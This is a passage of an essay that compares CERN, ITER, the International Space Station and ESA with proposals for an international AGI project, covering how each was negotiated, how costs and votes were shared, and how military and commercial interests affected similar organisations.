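# CERN, ITER, the International Space Station and ESA as models for an international AGI project

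## What AI governance writers take from the four projects

CERN, ITER, the International Space Station and the European Space Agency (ESA) are scientific and technical projects that governments agreed on and fund jointly. Several writers on AI governance cite projects of this kind as models for an international AGI project, in which several governments would jointly sponsor and oversee the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as capable humans, but writers define it differently. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, note that the term has no agreed definition and quote OpenAI's, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Others mean systems far more capable than any human.

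CERN is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva whose member states jointly run machines such as the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists discovered the Higgs boson. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor in the south of France. Its seven members (the European Union, the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea) want to show that fusion can supply energy on a large scale. The International Space Station is an orbiting laboratory that NASA, Russia's Roscosmos and other space agencies operate together. European states jointly develop rockets, satellites and space probes through ESA.

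Governments agreed to all four projects in peacetime, without a disaster or acute threat pushing them into something they would otherwise have refused. This matters because an agreement on AGI that comes only after a catastrophe may come too late. Since states have built costly and difficult things together without such a shock, an AGI project might not have to wait for one, although AGI may not be something states are willing to share in calm times.

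Writers on AI use the comparison for four purposes, and each needs its own evidence. CERN's existence is enough to show that such an agreement is possible. Someone who wants to copy CERN's design has to show that its features suit AI. The case for sharing costs depends on the economics of training AI models, and the case for legitimacy on who gets a say.

### Proof that states can agree

The idea of a "CERN for AI" dates back to at least 2019, the year of the oldest of seven earlier texts that Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) cite in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that CERN, the Space Station and ITER all involve cooperation among geopolitical rivals. The United States, China and Russia are all full members of ITER, and NASA and Roscosmos are partners in the Space Station. CERN, by contrast, had cooperation agreements with the Soviet Union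 from 1967, and Russia held observer status from 1991 to 2022, which is much less than membership. ITER and the Space Station are therefore stronger evidence than CERN that rivals will own something jointly.

Sastry and colleagues also described how rivals might work up to a large commitment. Each country invests a little, watches whether the others do the same, and then invests more. The more computing power a country has put into the common project, the less likely it is to be hiding another project of the same size, provided the other members know roughly how much hardware it owns in total. A member worried about safety could hold back its next contribution. The plan also needs a country to go first, and Sastry and colleagues were hopeful only if states had enough incentive to do so.

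The most developed recent proposal is *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, by 29 researchers and policy specialists, several of them at Oxford. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) cite CERN and ITER as precedents, along with the aircraft maker Airbus, the satellite organisation Intelsat and the Human Genome Project. They write that no direct precedent exists for multinational development of frontier AI (the most capable models existing at a given time), and that states would have to adapt the older arrangements a great deal to work at the speed AI development requires. The record therefore supports the claim that states can share large research projects, but not yet the claim that they can do so at the pace of AI companies.

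### A design to copy

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by a group that included researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, outlines four possible institutions. One of them, an "AI Safety Project", is modelled on CERN and ITER but would be smaller than an AGI project. It would bring leading researchers together to work on making AI reliable and harder to misuse. It would give them a great deal of computing power and engineering help, and obtain access to advanced models through agreements with their developers. Unlike CERN and ITER, the project would not have to be intergovernmental, since companies and civil society hold much of the expertise.

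Ho and colleagues saw two difficulties with the project. The first is that researchers with enough access to a model can copy its weights (the learned numbers that make it up), imitate it from its outputs or work out how to rebuild it. Companies therefore have commercial reasons to refuse access, and a leak could spread dangerous technology. Restricted membership and compartmentalised information would help, and some studies don't need access to the weights. The second difficulty is that a separate institution might draw safety researchers away from the laboratories building the most powerful systems, though dual appointments might reduce this problem. Ho and colleagues left open whether the project would be the best way to make AI safer.

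"International Institutions for Advanced AI" proposes a "Frontier AI Collaborative", rather than an institution modelled on CERN, to acquire or develop frontier AI systems and spread access to them. The precedents it gives for the Collaborative are the vaccine partnership Gavi, the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank, and the Atomic Development Authority, which governments discussed after the Second World War but never created. The paper seems to treat CERN as a good guide to organising research, and public health and nuclear control as better guides to holding and distributing a powerful technology.

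Later that year, Hausenloy and colleagues went much further, proposing a consortium called MAGIC that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computing power, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require cloud-computing companies to block runs over the limit. Researchers in a highly secure facility would first try to match existing models with systems they could prove safe, then move slowly to more capable ones. They would stop if the proof failed.

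Hausenloy and colleagues took from CERN and ITER the idea of gaining control by concentrating the best equipment in one place, where no single nation can easily reproduce it. But CERN's position rests on the cost of building a rival collider, which no treaty forbids. MAGIC would need a treaty banning rivals, because private companies already own the machines. To show that states might accept such a ban, the proposal cites the Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, and its model for secrecy is the wartime Manhattan Project. Both were responses to a danger people already recognised, so they are weak evidence that states would reach an agreement without a crisis. Hausenloy and colleagues also set aside the ban's political feasibility, which leaves the hardest part of their proposal undefended.

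Abecassis and colleagues adapt CERN's funding model, in which members pay in proportion to their means. Members of the AGI project could contribute money, computing power, data or talent, and would receive licences and access to match. A few core facilities would hold the critical mass of staff. Appointed leaders would run the project under the members' oversight, to avoid the slow search for consensus that has held back some earlier collaborations. The blueprint leaves the founding members to decide how much oversight to keep when the leaders must also move fast.

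### Sharing the cost

CERN, ITER and the Space Station all needed scientific equipment that was too expensive for any university and some countries. Sastry and colleagues saw the same pattern in AI and suggested that states share a large computing cluster, and possibly the next generation of chip factories. A year later Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the cost of a frontier training run at $10–100 million if the cost of the hardware is spread over its useful life, or closer to $1 billion in total outlay. Based on past trends, he expected the cost to reach $10–100 billion within a decade. He proposed a US-led partnership of American allies and private companies, with a data centre drawing five gigawatts, about as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce.

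Abecassis and colleagues distinguish the cost of training a model from the cost of running it, and the case for pooling follows from that distinction. The cost of running a model rises with use, so each country's bill depends on how much it uses the model. Training costs the same whether one country uses the model or twenty do, so countries that split the bill can afford a model that none could afford alone. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of a leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. They caution readers about the method and cite other forecasts that are considerably higher.

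Rising costs make sharing more attractive, but they also make the pooled budget more likely to fall short. By the blueprint's count for October 2025, the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The other G7 members together had 79,000, roughly a fourteenth as much. The European Union plans five "Gigafactories" with more than 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027, and the blueprint argues that pooled capacity could produce frontier models within a few years if investment also grows. It cites DeepSeek and Mistral, two companies that came near the frontier on smaller budgets.

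All this gives a middle-sized economy a good reason to join, but the United States has much less reason to, because American companies already pay for frontier development.

### Legitimacy

Sastry and colleagues made a different argument, about who is entitled to build AGI. They held that private companies face a legitimacy problem once their decisions could affect all of humanity, and that an international project would be more legitimate, especially if its members were democratically accountable and came from every region. But they warned that it could be among the most radical expansions of the power of international organisations in history, and that in the worst case an oppressive government might come to control it. They found no widespread agreement on how to govern such a project.

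Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, starts from the risk. Superhuman AI would endanger everyone, he reasons, so everyone deserves a share of the benefits, and neither a company seeking profit nor a government seeking national advantage should build the most dangerous systems. Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, wants countries and companies to pool their resources in one civilian effort, possibly spread over several sites. His plan runs in four overlapping steps:

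1. The partners design and build highly secure chips and data centres.
2. They pool their safety research and agree on the conditions for going further.
3. They scale AI well beyond human intelligence while keeping it aligned with human values.
4. They distribute the results around the world, in many cases as weaker versions of the system.

Security comes first because a thief could take whatever the project later invents. The merger is supposed to give the project a long enough lead to slow down when safety requires it, which companies in a close race can hardly do.

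Brundage admits that putting so much capability in one place could concentrate power dangerously. He would keep the AI in one place but spread control of it widely, and he regards CERN as a working example of this arrangement. The public would help set the rules for the AI's behaviour, the most serious decisions would need consent from many parties, and randomly chosen citizens might make some of those decisions. He presents these proposals as sketches. He judges that the idea has a low "policy readiness level" because nobody has worked out a plan detailed enough to answer doubts about feasibility or to fit the incentives of companies and states. He leaves military uses unresolved and is unsure whether to keep the CERN label.

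The best-known advocate of a CERN-style project is Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would favour a pause in building bigger models if every other company agreed to one. "I think so," he said, according to an extract from Robert Wright's newsletter in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He then described "an international CERN equivalent for AI" in which the best minds, including philosophers, social scientists and economists, would take the last steps to AGI together. He also called international cooperation "a little bit tricky at the moment". Wright remarked that the offer was easy to make, since no one expects all the competitors to agree soon.

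By the summer Hassabis was campaigning instead for an American-led standards body, modelled on the organisation that regulates Wall Street's brokers. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, it would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. In August, Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (2026) reported that he was using his move away from the daily running of Google DeepMind to press for independent oversight. He may well still want a CERN for AI, but a body that inspects what companies build is a much smaller request and requires no government to develop anything.

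### One label, unlike projects

Sastry and colleagues distinguished four things that a "CERN for AI" might do: supply computing power to any large research project, train frontier models, apply AI to public goods such as medicine and clean energy, or study AI safety. Only training frontier models comes close to an AGI project. Proposals for advanced AI also differ widely from one another.

| Proposal | What it would produce | Who would take part | What would happen to other developers |
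|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Safety research on companies' models | Governments, AI companies and civil society | They carry on |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Advanced AI with proofs of safety | All states that sign the treaty | Members ban their large training runs |
| Brundage | Superhuman AI for civilian use | A growing coalition of countries and companies | They continue, far behind the project |
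| Abecassis and colleagues | Frontier models under members' control | Middle-sized economies outside the United States and China | American and Chinese developers remain as rivals |

The last column matters most for anyone counting supporters, because MAGIC would end competition to build AGI, while the partnership in the blueprint would add a competitor, partly to strengthen its members' economies and armed forces. A government could reasonably want one and oppose the other. The texts are not all independent judgements, because some share authors. Brundage also co-wrote the 2023 paper on institutions and the 2024 paper on computing power, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio helped to write both the 2023 paper and the blueprint.

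*A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) presented CERN and the Human Brain Project, a large EU research programme, as possible inspirations for European AI laboratories. Since then, the EU has mostly funded computing capacity. Abecassis and colleagues list its "AI Factories" and public supercomputers such as Jupiter in Germany, which has 24,000 graphics processors, and value the EU's commitments at more than €20 billion. A multinational project could train frontier models on these machines, but they are not a programme to build AGI. The closest existing collaboration that Abecassis and colleagues mention is the Trillion Parameter Consortium, in which supercomputing centres and research laboratories from several countries develop very large models for science and engineering.

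## How the four projects were agreed

ESA took two years to get from a first political bargain to a signed treaty, CERN took three and ITER took 21. The Space Station's first agreement took four years, and the one that brought Russia in came ten years later. Some of this variation is unsurprising, since ESA's founders were allies who already ran joint space organisations, while ITER's included both Cold War superpowers. The rest depended on what each government wanted and what they all agreed to leave out.

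### CERN: accelerators but no reactor

In June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed that Western European countries share a research laboratory. He was speaking in Florence at a meeting of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture. The New York Times' *An Atomic Center in Europe Is Urged* (1950) described a nuclear physics centre with a cyclotron (a type of particle accelerator). UNESCO would help start the centre, and others would finance and run it.

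*CERN's early history revisited* (2005), by the former CERN head Schopper, holds that Rabi's Florence speech mostly summed up two earlier initiatives, and credits the idea to European physicists such as Edoardo Amaldi and Pierre Auger. The historian John Krige points out in Physics Today (2004) that nuclear physics in the late 1940s still meant bombs, reactors and state secrets, and that limits on sharing information hampered physicists on both sides of the Atlantic. The first Soviet atomic bomb, in August 1949, made that secrecy much less useful. Rabi's contribution was American permission, since he had the State Department's authorisation and Europeans took his speech as a sign that the United States would not obstruct them.

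Krige argues that the laboratory also served American policy in Europe. The United States wanted Western Europe to recover and resist Communism, with West Germany included but tied to its neighbours. At a joint laboratory, German physicists could return to work but do only civilian research. American technology had long drawn on European discoveries, and Europe could continue basic physics while American physicists returned to weapons work. Visiting Americans could also learn informally what foreign colleagues, including Soviet ones, were able to do. France's reason to agree was that a shared laboratory fitted its plan for containing Germany. A month before Rabi spoke, its foreign minister had proposed putting French and German coal and steel under common control as part of that plan. The scientists wanted machines that no European country could afford alone, and they wanted to stop losing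 colleagues to the United States.

In *CERN's early history revisited*, Krige later explained that he had not meant to settle who deserved the credit, so he and Schopper disagree about less than it seems. The European physicists supplied much of the plan, and American policy removed an obstacle they could not have removed themselves.

French scientists wanted CERN to have a reactor, but the founders gave it up to reach agreement. Allied law barred Germans from building reactors, so including one would have shut West Germany out. Rabi also expected governments to be too protective of their atomic programmes, and of their private dealings with Washington, to share a reactor. An accelerator was much easier to share because it offered no direct industrial or military advantage.

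Twelve countries, including communist Yugoslavia, appear in the treaty's first scale of contributions. They signed on 1 July 1953, and the treaty took effect on 29 September 1954. CERN's first accelerator ran in 1957 and a much larger one in 1959. The main terms, in the UK Foreign Office's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1960), were these:

- CERN was to have "no concern with work for military requirements" and had to publish its results or make them generally available.
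- Members could still withhold any information of their own if they thought that sharing it would harm their security.
- Each member paid according to its average national income over three years, up to 25 per cent of the basic budget. Britain and France each started at 23.84 per cent, West Germany at 17.70 and Greece at 0.97.
- Each member had one vote, so Greece counted for as much as Britain while paying about a twenty-fifth as much. A simple majority settled most questions.
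- A two-thirds majority could add further programmes, but no member had to pay for them.

CERN's treaty could take effect only when seven countries had ratified it, including Switzerland as host, and those countries had to provide at least 75 per cent of the contributions. It could therefore have taken effect if either Britain or France had stayed out, but not if both had. Members also had to stay for at least seven years before giving notice to leave. Even so, the Large Hadron Collider started in 2008, three years later than planned.

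### ITER: a long negotiation and a longer construction

The Soviet Union first proposed a joint fusion reactor in 1978, through the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scientists from the Soviet Union, the United States, Europe and Japan worked on the idea under the name INTOR. *A (Con)Fusion of Money and Politics* (McCray, 2014) says the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 ended the thaw between the superpowers and stopped progress. The teams kept meeting several times a year, but according to ITER's own history, INTOR never reached the design phase.

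Six years later the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov took the idea to Mikhail Gorbachev, the country's new leader, and the foreign minister put fusion on the agenda for Gorbachev's first summit with Ronald Reagan. The two leaders endorsed international cooperation on fusion at Geneva in November 1985. McCray gives several reasons why fusion suited them. Scientists on both sides already knew one another, the promise of clean energy had wide appeal, and a peaceful nuclear project looked good while the superpowers' arsenals were attracting condemnation. Fusion power was also so far from practical use that sharing the technology carried little risk.

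The parties to ITER wanted different machines, according to *The ways and means of ITER* (Åberg, 2021), which reconstructs the talks from archives. Japan needed energy and hoped for a quick route to industry. Many American researchers preferred smaller experiments, and the US Department of Energy saw no urgent need for a new source of power. Soviet planners could not afford the next machine or make all its parts. European scientists had a successor to their own reactor in mind and suspected ITER was a political gesture. But all four parties expected the next large reactor to be too expensive to build alone.

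The governments behind ITER held the project together by dividing it equally. Germany, Japan and the United States each offered to host the central design team and none would give way, so the team worked in all three countries, and the project's council had its formal seat in Moscow. The task force that studied this arrangement had listed twice as many drawbacks as advantages. The governments also left the design of fuel-breeding equipment, a technology that any commercial fusion plant would need, to their own laboratories.

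The ITER bargain nearly failed when the United States left in 1998. Annual American spending on fusion had fallen from about $600 million in the late 1970s to $232 million, in 1995 dollars, according to *The ITER Decision and U.S. Fusion R&D* in Issues in Science and Technology. Åberg judges that domestic finances and politics drove the withdrawal more than technical disputes did. By then oil was cheap and the Cold War was over, so two of the original reasons for the project had weakened. Japan, in a financial crisis, asked for a three-year delay, and Russia could not pay its full share. By 2001 the remaining parties had halved the design's cost and given up one of its main scientific aims, a plasma that would keep itself burning.

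Canada, Europe, Japan and Russia began negotiating that November to build the smaller machine. The United States returned in February 2003, when China also joined, and South Korea and India followed, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006). Canada left in December 2003, just as the parties deadlocked over whether to build at Cadarache in France or Rokkasho in Japan. Inventing Europe's *ITER* recounts that China and Russia backed France, while South Korea and the United States backed Japan. McCray adds that European opposition to the Iraq War made the dispute worse.

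Europe secured Japan's consent only in June 2005, in return for concessions. Japan and Europe would each put €339 million into related research in Japan. Europe would support a Japanese candidate for director-general, accept extra Japanese staff and let Japanese suppliers make some of the parts in Europe's share, worth about a tenth of the construction cost. The seven members signed the ITER Agreement in Paris in November 2006, and it took effect the following year.

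Under the agreement, Europe pays five elevenths of the construction cost and each of the other six members pays one eleventh. During construction, Europe has three votes and the others have one each. When consensus fails, a decision needs six votes, so Europe needs the support of at least three partners, and the other six can outvote it only if they all agree. Some decisions require unanimity.

ITER's members provide more than 80 per cent of the construction resources in kind, as parts or staff. This lets members spend public money at home and gives each of them experience of building a reactor, but it also divides the manufacture of single components between continents. The vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that holds the plasma, is also the first safety barrier. Akko Maas, a manager at ITER, remarked that any engineer would say a single company should make it, but its nine sectors came from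 Europe and South Korea. According to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026), South Korea took over two of Europe's sectors in 2016 and finished its four sectors in November 2024. Europe's last sector arrived in the autumn of 2026, 16 years after manufacturing began.

Planners first expected ITER to cost €5.9 billion and start work in 2016, according to *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026). Auditors now put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion, and inflation accounts for only part of the difference. ITER also missed a later target of producing a first, low-power plasma in 2025. Meeting it would have meant running a machine with known defects, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Research is scheduled to start in 2034, 49 years after the Geneva summit, and operation with deuterium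 and tritium, the fuel for fusion power, in 2039, according to the American Nuclear Society's *ITER begins operations at its magnet cold test facility*.

The newer schedule has held up so far. By July 2026 engineers had installed six of the nine large modules that make up the reactor's core, the sixth almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). It is hard to say how much of the earlier delay came from the division of labour, because nobody has built a machine like this before. But Åberg's archival evidence shows that the parties chose arrangements they knew to be inefficient because the likely alternative was no project.

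### The Space Station: an American project with partners

Reagan told NASA in January 1984 to build a permanently crewed space station within a decade, and he invited America's friends and allies to take part. The Soviet Union already had stations in orbit, and he wanted to show Western leadership in space. European governments, Japan and Canada wanted experience of human spaceflight that they could not easily get on their own. They signed an agreement with the United States in September 1988.

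By 1993 the station existed mainly on paper, and the House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling it. The collapse of the Soviet Union had left Russia with experienced engineers, a working station called Mir and very little money. American officials feared that the engineers would sell their skills to countries trying to build missiles. They also wanted Russia to stop transferring rocket-engine technology to India. Bringing Russia into the project helped with both problems and gave the station Russian hardware. Russia gained a future for its space programme and money, including about $400 million from NASA for joint work centred on Mir. The partners invited Russia in December 1993, and 15 governments signed a new agreement in January 1998. The first module reached orbit that November, and a crew moved in two years later, about six years after Reagan's deadline.

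Each partner owns, pays for and keeps legal control of the station modules it supplies, and has to share only the technical knowledge needed to make the parts work together. Partners settle many of their debts by barter, for example with equipment or launches. Outside the Russian section, NASA bears 76.6 per cent of the shared running costs, Japan 12.8, ESA 8.3 and Canada 2.3, and their rights to use the laboratories follow similar proportions. The partners aim for consensus, but NASA can generally decide if they do not reach it. The first American cost estimate was $8 billion. Together, the partners spent about €100 billion on development, assembly and ten years of operation, though the early estimate covered much less.

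In an interview for *Science Mega-Project Communities* (Robinson, 2019), Mark Uhran, who helped manage the International Space Station from NASA headquarters, described such projects as ones "for which no nation alone can bear the cost, or the risk". That description fits ITER better than it fits the station in 1984, when the United States meant to build the core itself and invited allies partly for political reasons.

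### ESA: three projects in one bargain

Western Europe had two joint space organisations in the 1960s, one for scientific satellites and one, ELDO, for a rocket that never put a satellite into orbit. Ministers meeting in Brussels in July 1973 agreed to replace both with a single agency, and they reached agreement by giving each of the largest countries the project it wanted most. France wanted a European rocket, which became Ariane, because the United States had attached restrictive conditions to launching a Franco-German communications satellite. West Germany wanted to build Spacelab, a laboratory that would fly in the American space shuttle, and Britain wanted a satellite for communication with ships. Each country paid more than half the cost of its own project and smaller shares of the others.

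Ten countries signed the ESA convention in May 1975. The agency began work at once, although the treaty did not take effect until October 1980, after the first Ariane had flown. The founders went from bargain to signature in only two years, after more than a decade of learning to work together, partly through their failures.

The convention made the 1973 bargain permanent. All members pay for the science programme and general running costs in proportion to national income. Rockets, communications satellites and most other large projects are optional, and the countries that join one agree on their shares. Each state has one vote, but only participants vote on matters that concern a single optional programme. They may leave if its costs rise more than 20 per cent above the agreed budget. Under the rule of fair return, a country's industry receives contracts roughly in proportion to what the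 country pays. This makes contributions easier to defend at home, although the work does not always go to the cheapest or most capable firm. ESA has also had long delays. Its newest large rocket, Ariane 6, first flew in 2024, about four years late.

### Whether a crisis was needed

None of the four agreements followed a disaster caused by the technology the governments planned to share. The space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, during the Space Station talks, but this made the station harder to build and gave nobody a new reason to share it. The closest case is CERN, whose founders had seen nuclear physics used to destroy Hiroshima and Nagasaki and responded by keeping weapons and reactors out of the laboratory.

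Political upheaval played a larger part in some of these agreements than in others. CERN was founded after war had ruined Europe and scientists had emigrated, and as the Cold War was beginning. Krige's account leaves little doubt that these conditions made governments more willing to share. ITER began because two leaders were looking for a way to ease a dangerous rivalry. ITER's *Conceived in Geneva, born in Reykjavik, baptized in Vienna* allows that they acted "despite the Cold War tension (or because of it)". Russia joined the International Space Station because the Soviet Union had collapsed. The station's original partners had agreed without any such shock, though during the Cold War. ESA's creation involved the least upheaval. Its founders were responding to a failed rocket programme and to dependence on American launchers, which were serious problems but hardly a crisis.

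INTOR had the same four parties as early ITER, much the same reactor concept and the same United Nations agency behind it. It stalled when relations between the superpowers worsened, and ITER, its successor, moved forward when their leaders wanted better relations. Fusion science had also advanced in the meantime, so politics cannot fully explain the difference. Improved superpower relations got ITER started, but they do not explain its signature in 2006, 15 years after the Cold War ended. That resulted from later bargaining over money, parts and jobs.

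Robinson's study of CERN, ITER and the Space Station, based on more than 70 interviews, recommends that scientific communities have plans ready for when a major power's core interests shift. Velikhov's proposal is a good example, since it built on years of work on INTOR. For AGI, the four cases suggest that states can agree before the technology has caused a catastrophe. They give much less reason to expect rivals to agree unless relations between them change. ITER and the Space Station, which both included Washington and Moscow, depended on such a change. ESA did not, and it united countries that were already allies.

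| | CERN | ITER | Space Station | ESA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposal or first bargain** | 1950 | 1985 | 1984 | 1973 |
| **Agreement signed** | 1953 | 2006 | 1988; 1998 with Russia | 1975 |
| **First working result** | Accelerator, 1957 | Research planned for 2034 | First resident crew, 2000 | Ariane launch, 1979 |
| **Costs** | By national income, capped at 25% | Europe 5/11, six others 1/11 each, mostly in kind | Partners fund their own modules and share running costs | By national income for science; agreed shares for optional projects |
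| **Votes** | One per state | Weighted, with three of nine for Europe during construction | Consensus, with NASA generally deciding if it fails | One per state |
| **Left out** | Reactors and military work | Joint design of fuel breeding; self-sustaining plasma | Common ownership; most technical know-how | Compulsory funding of rockets and applications |
| **Disaster caused by the technology** | None | None | None | None |
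| **Political upheaval** | Postwar ruin and the early Cold War | Superpower thaw | Soviet collapse, for Russia's entry | None comparable |

### Four successes and no failure rate

Writers on AI cite these four projects because they were established. Robinson likewise chose three of them as unusually effective examples of cooperation. A sample selected this way cannot show how often such proposals succeed, because it leaves out the ones that failed. INTOR is one failed proposal. Another is the "European MIT", which American officials and foundations supported after the war but nobody established, according to the publisher's synopsis of Krige's book at Blackwell's. An early attempt at joint European fusion research, in which CERN took part, produced an exchange of reports but no joint programme.

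Any lesson about design has the same problem. One vote per state, payment in kind and optional programmes all appear in projects that survived, but they may be just as common in projects that did not. Even a full list of proposals would need careful interpretation, because a regional accelerator and a reactor shared by rival superpowers are not equally hard to agree on. Nobody can tell from these four cases whether the chance of an AGI agreement is one in two or one in fifty.

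## What happened when military or commercial interests entered

If high stakes stop states from sharing a technology, the same governments should cooperate well on basic research and badly on anything they could sell or use in war. We can check this against two pairs of Western European organisations. Five countries belonged to both CERN and Euratom, a community for developing nuclear energy. Six belonged to both ESRO, which built scientific satellites, and ELDO, which tried to build a rocket. In each pair, the organisation with more at stake did worse, although the two also differed in other ways. Military and commercial interests have also entered CERN, ITER, the Space Station and ESA since their founding, with much more mixed results.

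### CERN and Euratom

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded Euratom in 1957, and all but Luxembourg already belonged to CERN. They wanted a nuclear industry that could compete on world markets and, according to *How (Not) to Build a Fast Breeder Reactor within Euratom*, a commercial reactor of their own. A common agency would control the supply of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in reactors and bombs. A joint research centre would develop reactor designs, and Euratom's Commission would license them to industry.

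France also had military aims. According to Deschamps (1997), *Why the EAEC failed*, it hoped to stop West Germany from overtaking it with American help, and it wanted its partners to share the cost of an isotope separation plant. Such a plant enriches uranium, raising the proportion that can sustain a chain reaction. Enriched uranium can be used in reactors or, if enriched much further, in bombs. In December 1960 France passed a law to create and fund a nuclear strike force, according to CVCE's *Les causes de l'échec de l'Euratom*. France's partners had no weapons programme and cared more about cost.

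These different aims led to different reactors. French reactors ran on natural uranium, which France could mine itself. American reactors needed enriched uranium, which the United States supplied under strict controls that ruled out military use. The ban didn't hinder France's partners, so they bought American power stations, and in November 1958 Euratom signed a cooperation agreement with Washington. France dropped its design in 1969 because it was too expensive. The editor of the news agency Agence Europe hoped this would revive Euratom, according to CVCE's *The causes of the failure*, but by then Euratom had gone through a crisis in 1965 and two years of stagnation.

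Some of Euratom's troubles had little to do with weapons. West Germany disliked public control of nuclear fuel and refused to pay Euratom's prices, which were far above world market prices. De Gaulle objected to any European body with powers over governments. Oil stayed plentiful, so nuclear power seemed less urgent. Members insisted on fair return, which split the research centre between four countries. The treaty did not require members to pool or coordinate their national research, so they duplicated one another's work.

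Euratom shrank but did not end. Its members gave up the common reactor and concentrated on research, including fusion, which Curli (2022) traces to the community's first five-year programme. The latest research programme began in 2021 with €1.38 billion, according to EUmonitor, and Europe is a member of ITER through Euratom. Governments kept sharing fusion research, which was decades from any market, but stopped trying to share the reactors they were about to sell. This contrast is better evidence than the one between Euratom and CERN, because the members and the treaty were the same.

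Some European countries have shared a dangerous and profitable nuclear technology. In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed a treaty to enrich uranium together, and their company, Urenco, still does so. Unlike Euratom's members, all three wanted the same product.

### ESRO and ELDO

ELDO grew out of Blue Streak, a ballistic missile that the British government cancelled in April 1960 and then offered as the first stage of a European satellite launcher. France would build the second stage, West Germany the third and Italy a test satellite. Krige and Russo (1994), in *Reflections on Europe in Space*, found that the countries' motives differed. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wanted to prove himself a good European before applying to join the Common Market. De Gaulle wanted British know-how, and through it American know-how, for France's nuclear missiles. German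 engineers saw a respectable way to return to rocketry after the V2, the missile Nazi Germany had used in the war, and an Italian rocket expert hoped to strengthen his country's own space programme.

Sweden and Switzerland joined ESRO but refused to join ELDO because they thought building a rocket would compromise their neutrality. Military stakes alone seem to have changed their decision.

ELDO launched eleven rockets between June 1964 and November 1971. Only the British stage was live on the first five, and it generally worked. The last six also carried live upper stages, and none put a satellite into orbit. In 1970 all three stages fired, but the nose cone failed to come off, leaving the rocket too heavy to reach orbit. The final rocket exploded soon after lift-off. Investigators traced the failure to the unit that measured the rocket's motion, according to *Europa 2*, an account by the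 French space agency CNES. Costs rose to almost four times the original estimate. Britain and Italy left the project in 1969, and France and West Germany paid for 90 per cent of the last version, according to the online encyclopedia daviddarling.info.

The usual explanation for ELDO's failure is bad management. In *The Secret of Apollo*, Johnson points out that ELDO's central staff could neither place contracts nor direct the engineering, while member states held back data the staff needed to fit the stages together. For the 1971 launch, each country sent its own engineers to French Guiana with their own computer programs for monitoring that country's stage. ESRO's staff, by contrast, placed contracts and borrowed project management methods from NASA. A book review published by NASA (2013) credits those methods with ESRO's success.

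Krige and Russo agree that ELDO's structure was poor, but they ask why governments chose it. Rockets had military and commercial value, so each government kept control of its own stage and decided how much to reveal to the others. On this account, the high stakes led to bad management, which then damaged the project. I see no conflict between blaming the management and blaming the stakes, but the stakes do not explain everything. Blue Streak was nearly ready when Germany was starting almost from nothing, so it made practical sense to leave Britain in charge of its own stage. ESRO also had an easier task, since others could launch its satellites. The Spectator (1970) noted that NASA had already launched several of them.

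Governments wound ELDO up in 1973 partly because its launches had failed. France was also ready to lead the development of Ariane, and Britain was pressing for a single European space agency. ELDO's next project was to have been a "space tug", a vehicle for moving loads between orbits, but the United States had decided not to build it with Europe. Ariane succeeded under ESA, with France managing the work, though it was at least as valuable commercially as ELDO's rocket. ELDO's failure is therefore stronger evidence that states cannot build a rocket together when nobody is in charge than that they cannot share one at all.

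Commercial interests also nearly broke up ESRO. Its founders had wanted an organisation devoted to science, but once American engineers had shown in 1965 that communications satellites worked, its members began moving it towards applications. They also fought over whether each country was getting a fair return in contracts. The ratio of a country's share of contracts to its share of the budget was about two for France, 0.75 for Italy and only 0.3 to 0.4 for Spain and Denmark. Spain threatened to leave in 1968 and Denmark in 1970, while Italy refused to pay for a pair of satellites that gave its firms little work. The members resolved the crisis by making most programmes optional, an arrangement that ESA inherited.

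### Military research on the Space Station

When the United States invited its allies to join the Space Station in 1984, NASA described it as a civilian laboratory, and the Pentagon said it had no need for a station. But NASA never promised to keep the military out. In December 1986 the Pentagon decided it might want the station after all, for research on "Star Wars", Reagan's missile defence programme, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. May Use Space Station for ‘Star Wars’*.

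None of the partners demanded a complete ban on military work. Europe and Japan would probably have accepted some, but they wanted decisions made by consensus so that they could judge each case. An American draft of early 1987 would instead have let the United States use its share of the station for national security and veto what partners did in their own modules. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, wrote that April that his country must be "prepared to go forward alone" if cooperation required too many concessions. The partners were then planning to spend about $3.8 billion between them, according to figures in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987).

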